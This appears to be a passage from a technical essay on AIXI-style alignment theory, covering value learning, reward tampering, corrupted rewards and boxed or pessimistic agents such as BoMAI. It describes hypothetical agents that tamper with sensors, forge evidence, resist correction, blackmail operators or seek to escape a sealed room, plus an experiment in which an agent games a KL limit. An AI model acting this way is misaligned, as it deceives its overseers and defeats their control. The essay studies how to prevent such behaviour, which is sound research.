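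The death reading gives the designer more freedom, since a history that stops can have any utility, within the limits of continuity. The Choquet integral fixes that utility at the worst score any continuation could bring, but makes the value somewhat easier to compute. Wyeth and Hutter show that if the utility is continuous, never negative and approximable from below by a program, then a program can also approximate the best achievable value from below, with estimates that approach it and never fall. The death reading lacks this property in general when rewards can be negative. The practical gain is small, because Leike and Hutter's approximations to AIXI need only limit computability, meaning that a program's estimates eventually settle, though nobody can tell when. Wyeth and Hutter also admit that ignorance by itself does not justify assuming the worst, and that a well-founded way of rescaling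 might be better.

### Finding the goal inside the model

After bounding the utility and choosing a value for silence, the designer must still define what a greenhouse is. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and nothing in their memory is labelled as a greenhouse.

Suppose two programs output the same percepts for every possible sequence of actions. One simulates the air, the plants and the thermometer. The other, ten bits shorter, computes only the thermometer. No experience can distinguish them, so the shorter program always has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. This is harmless if the designer's rule identifies no greenhouse in the shorter program and scores it 0 whatever the agent does, because the program then favours no action. But if the rule wrongly identifies the simulated thermometer as the greenhouse, the agent has a reason to fetch the match after all. Unlimited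 computing power would not help, because the error is in the rule itself.

The difficulty also arises when an agent changes its theory of physics. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and its model may not mention them. Its goal no longer refers to anything, and it cannot plan until a person or procedure translates the goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the agent's account of what exists. AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal refers only to percepts, which stay the same through any change of theory. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and a reward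 signal is only a proxy for it.

His own method translates between models with a finite number of states. It looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each state of the new model into probabilities over states of the old one, and a second map, written $\phi^{-1}$, that goes back. If $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ are the tables of what action $x$ does in the old and new models, the maps should make

$$T_1^x\approx\phi^{-1}\,T_0^x\,\phi.$$

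Translating from the new model into the old one, acting there and translating back should predict how the new model behaves. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar observations. A computer search adjusts the two translation maps to reduce the total error.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers it has five. The best map from ten searches matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third squares. The agent therefore still wants the right-hand end, as one would hope. If its goal had been the old third square, the same map would have given the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the new middle square about 0.5, which also seems reasonable.

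De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and it requires the agent to keep the same sensors and motors. The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached an end, while people and their welfare have no such fixed marker. The method also compares behaviour, so it gives no basis for choosing the program with a greenhouse over the one that computes only a thermometer when both predict the same percepts.

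### Proving that behaviour is bad

In another forum debate in 2012, a sceptic said that a mathematical proof that AIXI would turn against people would immediately change his opinion of MIRI's work. Someone replied that formally specifying what AIXI will do is easy, because that is its definition, but proving that this is not what we want also requires a formal specification of what we want. That is much harder, and the lack of such a specification was the problem MIRI's work was meant to solve.

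The sceptic called this an excuse and said one could at least show whether AIXI distinguishes between doing a task and manipulating its own input. That was a fair demand, and Ring and Orseau had largely met it the year before. But they could do so because they had put everything the designer cares about into the inner environment, which amounts to a small formal statement of what somebody wants.

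Proving that an agent is dangerous may not require a complete theory of human values. Hibbard observes that every sane person gives human extinction nearly the lowest possible value, so it would be enough to prove that the agent would cause extinction. The proof would still need a rule for recognising living people in an arbitrary program, which neither Hibbard's descriptions nor de Blanc's maps provide. Designing a utility function is much harder, because the function must also rank all the futures in which people survive. Hibbard cites a review of the psychological literature by Muehlhauser and Helm, who concluded that people cannot accurately write down their own values.

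## Can the agent learn what people value?

If people can't write down their values, an agent might work them out from evidence. Dewey's value learner, which he proposed in 2011 to replace fixed reward signals, starts with a pool of possible utility functions and revises its confidence in each as its history grows. *Value learners & wireheading* describes the decision rule in words. In symbols, the agent chooses

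$$a_t:=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h}\Pr(h\mid a)\sum_{u}P(u\mid h)\,u(h),$$

where $h$ is a complete history that might follow from action $a$. The inner sum scores each possible future with the utility functions the agent would believe in if that future came about.

The essay's example is a drone bringing its owner a sandwich, either at work or at home. Suppose the drone is 60 per cent sure that the owner wants the sandwich at work. Flying straight there is worth 0.6. If phoning first has no drawback and settles the question, it is worth 1, because $P(u\mid h)$ reflects the owner's answer.

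Now suppose the drone can send itself a message in the owner's name, asking for delivery to work. If $P(u\mid h)$, the rule linking evidence to values, treats every message as genuine, the forgery is also worth 1. If the rule doesn't count a forged message as evidence, the forgery is worth only 0.6. Whether the drone serves its owner therefore depends on this rule, which the formula leaves the designer to supply. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when some kinds of value-learning agent steer what they learn in this way, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem.

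### Reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposed a rule that keeps the convenience of reward. The agent takes one action, which leads to a state $s$. A principal, such as a chess judge, sees the state and sends a reward equal to the state's true utility $u^*(s)$. The agent receives a reward $r$, which may differ from $u^*(s)$ if the agent has tampered with its sensor.

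The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that it will receive reward $r$ in state $s$, including any effect of tampering. $C(u)$ is its prior over utility functions, which implies a probability $C(r\mid s)$ that the true utility of $s$ is $r$. The value of an action is

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r).$$

On its own, this does not stop the agent from tampering as before. Once the agent has received $r$ in state $s$, it keeps only the utility functions that give $s$ the utility $r$, so the expected utility always equals the reward.

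In one chess example, the agent assigns probability 2/3 to the true utility function, which scores a loss as −1, and 1/3 to another that scores a loss as 1. Both score a neutral position as 0. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report 1. A report of 1 for a loss rules out the true utility function, so the agent values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow an action only if $B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$ for every reward and every state the action might lead to. The rigged loss fails this test, because the agent is certain to see a 1 but gives only a 1/3 probability to a loss being worth 1. For any permitted action,

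$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=C(u),$$

so the value reduces to $\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$. The received reward has dropped out. Losing is now worth $-\tfrac23+\tfrac13=-\tfrac13$, and the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the reward that arrives, but it can't expect in advance to shift its beliefs in a direction it chooses. They compare this to a fridge: deciding to look inside tells you nothing about whether there is milk, but seeing milk does.

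They also tested the idea in a toy world with 20 states, ten possible utility functions and four sensor settings, one of which always reported the maximum reward. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose that setting. The constrained agent chose only among the permitted actions, and under most parameter settings these were all honest.

The condition removes the incentive to tamper but still permits some tampering. In the neutral position, an agent that freezes its sensor at 0 meets the condition, because it expected a 0 anyway. The proof also covers only a single action and a single reward.

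The prior must also make $B$ and $C$ agree exactly in every state where the sensor is honest, a stricter requirement. Otherwise the test will forbid honest actions. If the agent has learnt to predict with 95 per cent confidence that a judge will score a loss as −1, but $C$ still gives that score a probability of 2/3, any honest move that might lose fails the test. In their 2018 report on the alignment problem, Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that in some cases no policy may pass a test of this kind. They suggest extracting $C$ from $B$ using a few states known to be honest, which works in the toy world because the list of utility functions is short. They leave open whether two Solomonoff-style priors, one over environments and one over utility functions, could be made to agree closely enough.

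### When the evidence may be false

Value reinforcement learning assumes that the reward is correct unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) drop that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward, which may differ because of a software bug, a faulty sensor, tampering or a mistaken supervisor. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the true rewards.

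One of their examples is a household robot that gets full reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. Suppose the sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, and the robot has 100 steps to divide between them. The readings are either both right or both reversed. If the robot spends 70 steps in the shower, it misses 30 units of reward if the readings are right and 70 if they are reversed. The two losses always add up to 100, so no plan can guarantee a loss below 50.

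The general proof works the same way. If every kind of corruption is possible, each environment has a mirror in which every true reward $R$ becomes $1-R$, but different sensor errors make the readings the same. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it acts the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two add up to the number of steps $t$. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the original environment. The highest total in the mirror is then $t-m$. A policy that earns $G$ in the original has a regret of $M-G$ there and $G-m$ in the mirror. These sum to $M-m$, so at least one is $(M-m)/2$ or more. The worst-case regret of every agent is therefore at least half of the largest possible regret.

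That is unsurprising, as Everitt and colleagues say, because unlimited corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. Their next result is more troubling because it assumes that only a few states are corrupt, that the environment has no traps, that the agent can stay wherever it likes and that high-reward states are common. The agent also has the right aim: it maximises expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. With 100 states, of which two may be corrupt, such an agent can still end up receiving a true reward of 0.01 a step when it could have received 1. It settles in the state whose reading looks best to it. In the worst case that reading is false, and the state with the lowest reading is really the best. The agent never finds out, because it can observe a state's reward only from within that state.

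The solution is decoupled data, meaning information about a state that the agent can obtain elsewhere. Suppose there are two states, and in each the agent receives a report that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If at most one state gives false reports, these reports must be true, because otherwise both states would be wrong. If each state reported only on itself, the agent couldn't tell whether the first report was false, the second was false, or both were true. In general, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of any state it can observe from a known safe state or from more than $2q$ states. With $q=2$, at least three of the reports from any five states are true, so a majority vote gives the right answer.

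Everitt and colleagues use this condition to compare sources of evidence:

- Ordinary reward fails unless there is no corruption at all, since each state reports only on itself.
- Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the reward from a person's actions, does better but may still fail. An action mostly reveals the value of nearby states, so there may be too few independent reports.
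- Stories can describe any state and can reach the agent almost anywhere.
- A supervisor can evaluate any state while the agent is back in a laboratory whose sensors people have checked.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" argues that stories and supervised evaluation can deal with faulty sensors under reasonably realistic assumptions. Where decoupled data are unavailable, it suggests that the agent choose at random among all states with a high observed reward, instead of going to the state with the highest. With two corrupt states in 100, and the other assumptions unchanged, this limits average regret to about 0.26 per step, compared with the 0.99 above.

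A majority vote works because the sensor's faults depend on where the agent is. It doesn't help if all five reports rely on the same person's mistaken judgement.

### A remedy for each fault

In the 2018 report, which a report on reward tampering superseded in 2019, Everitt and Hutter try to list everything that could make an agent's goal differ from its designer's. They compare three ways of providing reward. A designer can program the reward function in advance, a person can hand out rewards directly, or the agent can have a reward predictor, a component that keeps learning a reward function from data people provide. They find more problems than solutions when a person hands out the rewards. In one scenario, a robot takes its owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever it gets less than full reward. They prefer the reward predictor because it allows at least a partial remedy for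 each problem on the list.

| Source of misalignment | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the reward signal or reward function | A system administration program finds the variable that holds its reward and changes it | Score imagined futures with the present reward function instead of predicting future rewards |
| Accidental or hostile changes to the goal | A self-improving agent damages its own reward function | Make the agent foresee that a changed goal will change its later actions |
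| A badly specified reward function | A boat-racing program circles the same targets and never finishes the race | Let people keep correcting the function |
| False observations | A surveillance system rewarded for low crime disables its cameras | Let people keep correcting the function (a partial remedy) |
| Deliberate corruption of the training data | A program that runs a city submits citizens' feedback in its own favour | Change how the agent uses data it has not yet received |
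| Corruption of the data as a side effect | An accident inflates the reward, and the predictor then encourages the agent to repeat it | Decoupled data |

The drone's forged message was an example of deliberate data corruption. Suppose the agent already knows people disapprove of stealing, but the reward predictor hasn't learnt this yet. An agent that judges its plans by the current predictor will steal until somebody corrects it. It has no reason to forge data, because future data don't affect its current evaluation. But if it also foresees changes to its goal, it has a reason to stop people from correcting it, for the same reason that a chess program resists a new goal if it evaluates self-modification realistically.

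If an agent judges plans by what the predictor will later believe, it expects the correction and may never start stealing. But it can also plan to feed the predictor false data. Everitt and Hutter give two ways to prevent that. The agent and the predictor can share one set of Bayesian beliefs, since a Bayesian reasoner can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction, or the designer can add a test like the one in value reinforcement learning.

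Their other proposal is to evaluate each plan with the data that people would have provided if the agent had followed some fixed default policy from the start. The agent then gains nothing by forging messages, because the default policy wouldn't have forged them. But the agent also can't benefit from asking a question that the default policy would never ask, so the drone's phone call loses its value too.

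Everitt and Hutter describe the resulting designs as having "seemingly manageable" problems, a claim about as strong as their argument supports. Every design relies on decoupled data and on a predictor that can interpret them, and they don't establish how rich the data must be. The predictor also needs an accurate model of how a person's behaviour relates to what that person wants.

### One choice, three explanations

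Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to learn what a person values. They describe a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and errors. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$.

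Suppose that Ana, offered tea or coffee, takes tea. At least three pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What a helpful agent should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Anything |

Watching Ana for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows her whole policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, and the same three constructions still work. One can also pair any reward function with a planner that ignores it and produces her policy. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is one more action, and an anti-rational Ana who wants coffee would say she wants tea.

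Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Ockham's razor does not remove the anti-rational and indifferent explanations, far-fetched as they may seem. They measure simplicity as AIXI's prior does, by the length of the shortest program. Given any pair that fits Ana's behaviour, one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", produces her policy. A few more instructions turn her policy into the indifferent pair, by writing a planner that always outputs that policy and setting all rewards to 0. If these instructions take $c$ bits in total, no pair that fits is more than $c$ bits shorter than the indifferent pair. The same argument applies to a pair in which Ana is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever she in fact does.

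The anti-rational pair is simple for another reason. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few bits and leaves the behaviour unchanged. So an account that gives Ana exactly the opposite values is about as short as the correct account of her values and biases.

They also argue that the correct account is much longer than the indifferent one, but they call this a conjecture. An account of human bias must be detailed. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational. If the correct account needs 500 more bits than the indifferent pair, the prior makes the indifferent pair $2^{500}$ times more probable, and no observation of behaviour can change that ratio.

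These results hold only up to a constant that depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the theorem is false in some languages, because a language can give the correct pair the shortest code of all. If reversing a pair added ten bits to its code, the correct values would have 1,024 times the weight of their opposites, a strong preference in practice. But there is no reason to expect the correct pair to have the shorter code. An instruction to pick the lowest reward is about as long as an instruction to pick the highest, so a small detail of the language would determine which values the agent served.

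### What has to be added

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is, but they don't conclude that learning values is hopeless. The theorem applies to people too, yet people often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and want to find the smallest set that would let an agent infer the rest from data.

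Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. This assumption rules out the anti-rational and indifferent planners, but it makes the agent interpret every regular mistake as a preference. If a man wants to stop smoking but accepts nine of the ten cigarettes he is offered, noisy rationality implies that he values smoking above abstaining by $\ln 9\approx2.2$ units, so an agent that assumes noisy rationality will buy him cigarettes. More data of the same kind would only make the agent more confident that he prefers to smoke.

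Decoupled data can correct this only if the agent knows which evidence to trust. If the man says he wants to stop smoking, somebody has to decide that his words reveal his values and that his smoking is the error. This normative assumption is reasonable, but it fails for someone who says what others want to hear.

Vanessa Kosoy, whose learning-theoretic agenda seeks a mathematical theory of agents and of alignment, takes a different approach and starts by defining agency. Her measure of how well a policy $\pi$ pursues a utility function $u$ is

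$$g(\pi\mid u)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi'}\big[V_u^{\pi'}\ge V_u^{\pi}\big],$$

where $\pi'$ is a policy drawn at random from a distribution that favours simple ones. The score is high if few random policies would do as well by the standard of $u$. An observer then looks for a utility function that is short and has a high score. The penalty for length counts against utility functions that merely reward whatever the person happens to do.

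Suppose that Ana takes tea ten times in a row, and assume for simplicity that all 1,024 possible patterns of ten choices are equally likely. If she wants tea, no other pattern does as well as hers, so that goal scores 10 bits. If she wants coffee, or wants nothing, every pattern does at least as well as hers, so the score is 0. The measure therefore rules out the explanations that she is anti-rational or indifferent, without needing a separate model of her biases.

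It does so by assuming that people pursue their own goals better than chance would, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. This is much weaker than assuming noisy rationality, but if the smoker's ten choices are the only evidence, it still leads to the conclusion that he wants to smoke. Wanting to smoke scores about 6.5 bits, and wanting to stop scores almost nothing. Any evidence that he wants to stop has to come from the rest of his life, such as the nicotine patches he buys, and it has to outweigh the evidence from those ten choices.

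## Can a universal agent be proved safe?

An agent that has learnt people's values wrongly, or is still learning them, may do something irreversible. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and several co-authors have therefore looked for agents that avoid disaster even when their goal is wrong. These agents have a hypothesis class as broad as AIXI's but differ from AIXI in what they plan for and what they do when uncertain.

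### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that should have no use for power over the outside world. It runs on a disconnected computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. It acts in episodes with a fixed number of steps and tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. If the operator goes to open the door early, the episode's remaining steps all get a reward of 0 and finish before the door opens.

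Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and BoMAI expects a reward of 0.7 per step. After 40 steps, it could persuade the operator to leave the room and seize a power station on its behalf. Leaving would end the episode, so BoMAI would lose the 42 units of reward it expected from the remaining steps, and nothing that happened outside could make up for them. Both the room and the short horizon are necessary. If BoMAI also maximised reward from later episodes, the power station might help it then, and if the room leaked, BoMAI could act on the world before the episode ended. The operator's role is to judge work that no program can score, not to make the system safe.

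BoMAI has to explore, since AIXI may stop exploring too soon. But an agent that tries everything in a dangerous world eventually destroys itself, so BoMAI hands some whole episodes to a human mentor, who chooses the actions. The probability of a handover is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it about the world and the mentor, capped at 1. An episode's expected information gain is at least this probability times the expected gain from a handover, so it is at least proportional to the square of the probability. Because BoMAI's prior contains only finite uncertainty, these squares have a finite sum, which is how Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability goes to zero. They also prove that any shortfall in BoMAI's reward relative to the mentor's goes to zero, provided that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

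The room makes BoMAI unambitious only if BoMAI believes that outside events can't affect its reward. As with the camera and the magic box, its past rewards fit two hypotheses. The reward may be the number the operator types, or it may be the number stored in the computer's memory. If the second is true, BoMAI might get more reward by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that changes the stored number.

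Cohen and colleagues deal with this through the prior. BoMAI plans with its single most probable world-model, which is a program that runs in two phases. During an episode, the program prints observations and rewards using a limited number $\ell$ of memory cells. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but cannot print. Its prior weight is proportional to $\lambda^\ell$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so programs that need more memory during episodes get less prior weight. If the rewards depend only on what happens in the room, the program can wait until the episode is over to simulate the rest of the world, but if they depend on what the operator does afterwards, it has to simulate that before printing them, which should take more memory.

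Suppose the prior also favours short programs, as AIXI's does, and the dangerous program is ten bits shorter than the harmless one but needs 40 more cells. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, the dangerous program still starts with about 15 times the harmless one's weight, but if $\lambda$ is 0.5, it starts with about a billionth of that weight.

The safety theorem is that, as $\lambda$ goes to zero, the probability that BoMAI's model is benign from some episode onwards goes to one. A benign model is one whose rewards match some feature of the real world that BoMAI can't influence by way of events outside the room. The preprint, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), derives this from three statements:

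- BoMAI's model eventually predicts the results of BoMAI's own behaviour as accurately as one likes. This is a theorem.
- If $\lambda$ is small enough, the model will probably, from some point on, never use more memory than a perfectly accurate model needs. This is also a theorem.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than that. This is an assumption.

The assumption is plausible, because a room is smaller than a room and the world outside it, but it is hard to check. The evidence offered is that good agents on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks used more memory in larger environments. This supports the general idea that larger systems need larger models, but it is weak evidence about a model that summarises the outside world in a few crude rules. The definition of "benign" also assumes that the real world has a true state, which AIXI's formalism does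 not define.

The theorem does not give a value for $\lambda$ or a time by which its guarantee holds. A very small $\lambda$ also slows learning. Even if $\lambda$ is 0.5, when an accurate model of the room needs a million cells, BoMAI needs about a million bits of evidence before it prefers that model to one that uses no memory. In the 2021 version of their work, Cohen and colleagues admit they have only informal arguments about BoMAI's behaviour before the limit. They expect it to learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

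An unambitious agent can still do harm. BoMAI is rewarded for convincing answers, whether or not they are correct, so the operator may leave the room with a wrong one. Cohen and colleagues think people could correct such failures by trial and error, for example by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its own proposal. They also consider blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens damage outside the room unless it gets full reward. The operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving, but only if they know which of their own actions would cause the damage.

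### Planning for the worst plausible case

BoMAI is confined to text and a closed room. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that can act in the open. It ranks its world-models by probability and takes them from the top until together they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. It then follows the policy

$$\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V_\nu^\pi,$$

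where $\mathcal M^\beta$ is the resulting set of models. In other words, it picks the policy whose worst result within the set is best.

Suppose a hospital robot can take a familiar corridor or an untried short cut, and has three models of the short cut:

| Model of the short cut | Probability | Value of corridor | Value of short cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Crowded | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
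| Ends in a stairwell | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0 |

AIXI averages over all three models, values the short cut at 0.75 and takes it. With $\beta=0.8$, the pessimistic robot considers only the first two models, which have a total probability of 0.9. It also takes the short cut, because the worst result under those models is 0.7. With $\beta=0.95$, it has to include the stairwell model too, so it keeps to the corridor.

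On its own, a robot like this would never discover that the short cut is safe, so it too has a mentor. At each step, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs and uses them to calculate the reward the mentor would get. If that exceeds the robot's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor act. With a margin drawn evenly between 0 and 2, a robot that calculates a worst-case value of 0.6 for itself and 0.9 for the mentor lets the mentor act 15 per cent of the time. A robot whose own worst-case value is 0 always lets the mentor act.

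Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds that of the mentor's, to within an arbitrarily small margin, and that the probability of the agent asking the mentor goes to zero. The proof again assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the agent's hypotheses. They prove no bound on how long this takes.

Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened before. The agent's hypotheses include an environment $\mu_E$ that behaves exactly like the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens, and then gives a reward of 0 for ever. The dogmatic prior used the same kind of hell to stop AIXI exploring. Until $E$ happens, the two environments predict the same percepts, so the weight of $\mu_E$ remains a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the weight of $\mu$. As long as $\mu_E$ is in the set, any policy that causes $E$ now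 has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore does something else or, if every policy is worth 0, asks the mentor. Hence

$$\Pr[\text{the agent never causes }E\text{ for the first time}]\ge1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment.

It's enough that some program could detect $E$ from the history, within the time and memory limits on the world-models. Nobody has to define $E$ or recognise it when it happens. This avoids much of the difficulty of writing down human values, but the agent has to be extremely pessimistic. If the true environment has a weight of 1 in 1,000 and $\mu_E$ is ten bits longer, $\beta$ must be within about $10^{-8}$ of 1 to keep the risk below 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter reply that a long period under the mentor's control could first raise the true environment's weight considerably.

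The guarantee covers only the last step before the event. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between heads, with reward 1, and tails, with reward 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more often. Let $E$ be the event that an observer becomes 99 per cent sure that the choices favour heads. $E$ would probably never happen under the mentor alone, but with the agent it eventually happens with probability one, whatever $\beta$ is. By the theorem, if $\beta$ is high enough, the choice that convinces the observer is probably the mentor's. So a series of permitted actions can lead to a point where a trusted person's ordinary action sets off the event.

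*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) obtains a similar guarantee for a simpler agent. The agent maximises expected reward like AIXI, but believes rewards could be as low as $-L$, although the real ones are always between 0 and 1. Once it is used to high rewards, it sees little to gain and a great deal to lose from trying anything new. Suppose it expects 0.9 and is considering a plan that will bring either 1 or the worst possible reward for ever. It accepts up to a 10 per cent risk of the worst reward if that reward is 0, but no more than 0.1 per cent if it is −99. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value drops to −1 or below, and also at random for periods that become rarer but longer.

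They prove that no sufficiently simple event happens for the first time through the agent's own choice. Unlike the 2020 result, this bound does not depend on the environment's complexity. They also give a rate at which the agent catches up with its best mentor. Over the first $T$ steps, the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than that mentor grows little faster than $T^{2/3}$.

In practice this could still be very slow. The bound on the sum of squared shortfalls contains the term $6(L+1)^2T^{2/3}$, while the sum itself can never exceed $T$. With $L=99$, the bound is therefore uninformative for roughly the first $2\times10^{14}$ steps. The agent may do much better than this upper limit, but protecting against more complex events requires a larger $L$, which weakens the bound. A hell hypothesis that takes 20 extra bits to describe has about a millionth of the weight, so $L$ has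 to be around a million for it to deter the agent. The agent also relies on the mentor for a long time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the random stretches alone leave the mentor in charge for about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step.

### Staying close to an imitator

Instead of making the agent fear new situations, a designer can require it to behave much like someone trusted. Developers of language models do something similar. They first train a base model to predict human text, then train it further for reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. They usually measure the distance by the KL divergence,

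$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)=\sum_x\pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\xi(x)},$$

where $x$ runs over possible sequences of actions, $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\xi$ is the imitator. This is the average amount of evidence, in units called nats, that an observer would gain for the actions coming from $\pi$ and not $\xi$. It is infinite if $\pi$ ever does something that $\xi$ rules out. Making an action certain when the imitator gives it probability $p$ costs $\ln(1/p)$ nats.

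Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can be close to an imitator without being close to the person it imitates. Suppose an engineer would never press a certain red button, but the imitator has seen too little to rule out a press and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The engineer is 0.001 nats from the imitator. An agent that always presses the button is 6.9 nats from the imitator and infinitely far from the engineer.

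They show that a Bayesian imitator that uses Solomonoff's prior will always leave such openings. Any hypothesis about how the engineer behaves can be altered by adding the instruction "after event $E$, switch to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward". If $E$ has never happened, the altered hypothesis fits the past as well as the original. If the instruction takes $\Delta$ bits, these altered hypotheses hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's probability. After $E$, an agent can therefore follow the high-reward policy for the rest of its lifetime with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most $\Delta$ bits, which is about 21 nats if $\Delta$ is 30.

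The instruction is short if the event, the goal and one other number needed to search for the policy are all simple to describe, and adding up rewards is a simple goal. The theorem doesn't show that the high-reward policy is harmful, but if the agent can only get nearly maximal reward by taking over its reward signal, a KL limit of this size will not prevent that takeover.

More data about the engineer helps surprisingly little. It rules out events that have already happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous amounts of data. Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another standard measure, is worse, because even if the imitation is perfect, the only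 actions that become more likely are those that maximise the faulty reward.

They also ran an experiment in which the language model Mixtral-8x7B, before any training for reward, played a student in a written conversation and an agent played the teacher. A second model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and this score was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the imitator, and the agent could diverge from it by at most 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (pieces of words).

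With 20 nats, the teacher learnt to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agent spent most of its allowance on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing cost almost nothing. With 10 nats it did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
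|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

With an allowance of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the imitator does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a real teacher would keep answering a student with silence in even one conversation in 22,000, so the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral. Silence was no rarer in longer conversations with the same total allowance. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent needs only a small allowance to switch an imitator to a simple pattern, but the theorem's policies are simple because they maximise reward, and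 silence is simple for other reasons. Silence is also a mild failure, and the evidence comes from seven training runs, one of which they discarded because the agent had learnt too little.

Their alternative uses a pessimistic imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the engineer gives it. If one model gives braking a probability of 0.9 and steering 0.1, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the imitator brakes with probability 0.7, steers with probability 0.1, and asks for help with the remaining 0.2. If the true model of the engineer is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the engineer does. Any policy within a given KL distance of the imitator is then at least as close to the engineer, so it never presses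 the red button.

No one knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but if a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues wouldn't rely on one without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. The agent may also have to ask for help often, and a limit that prevents inhuman behaviour may exclude some of the best solutions.

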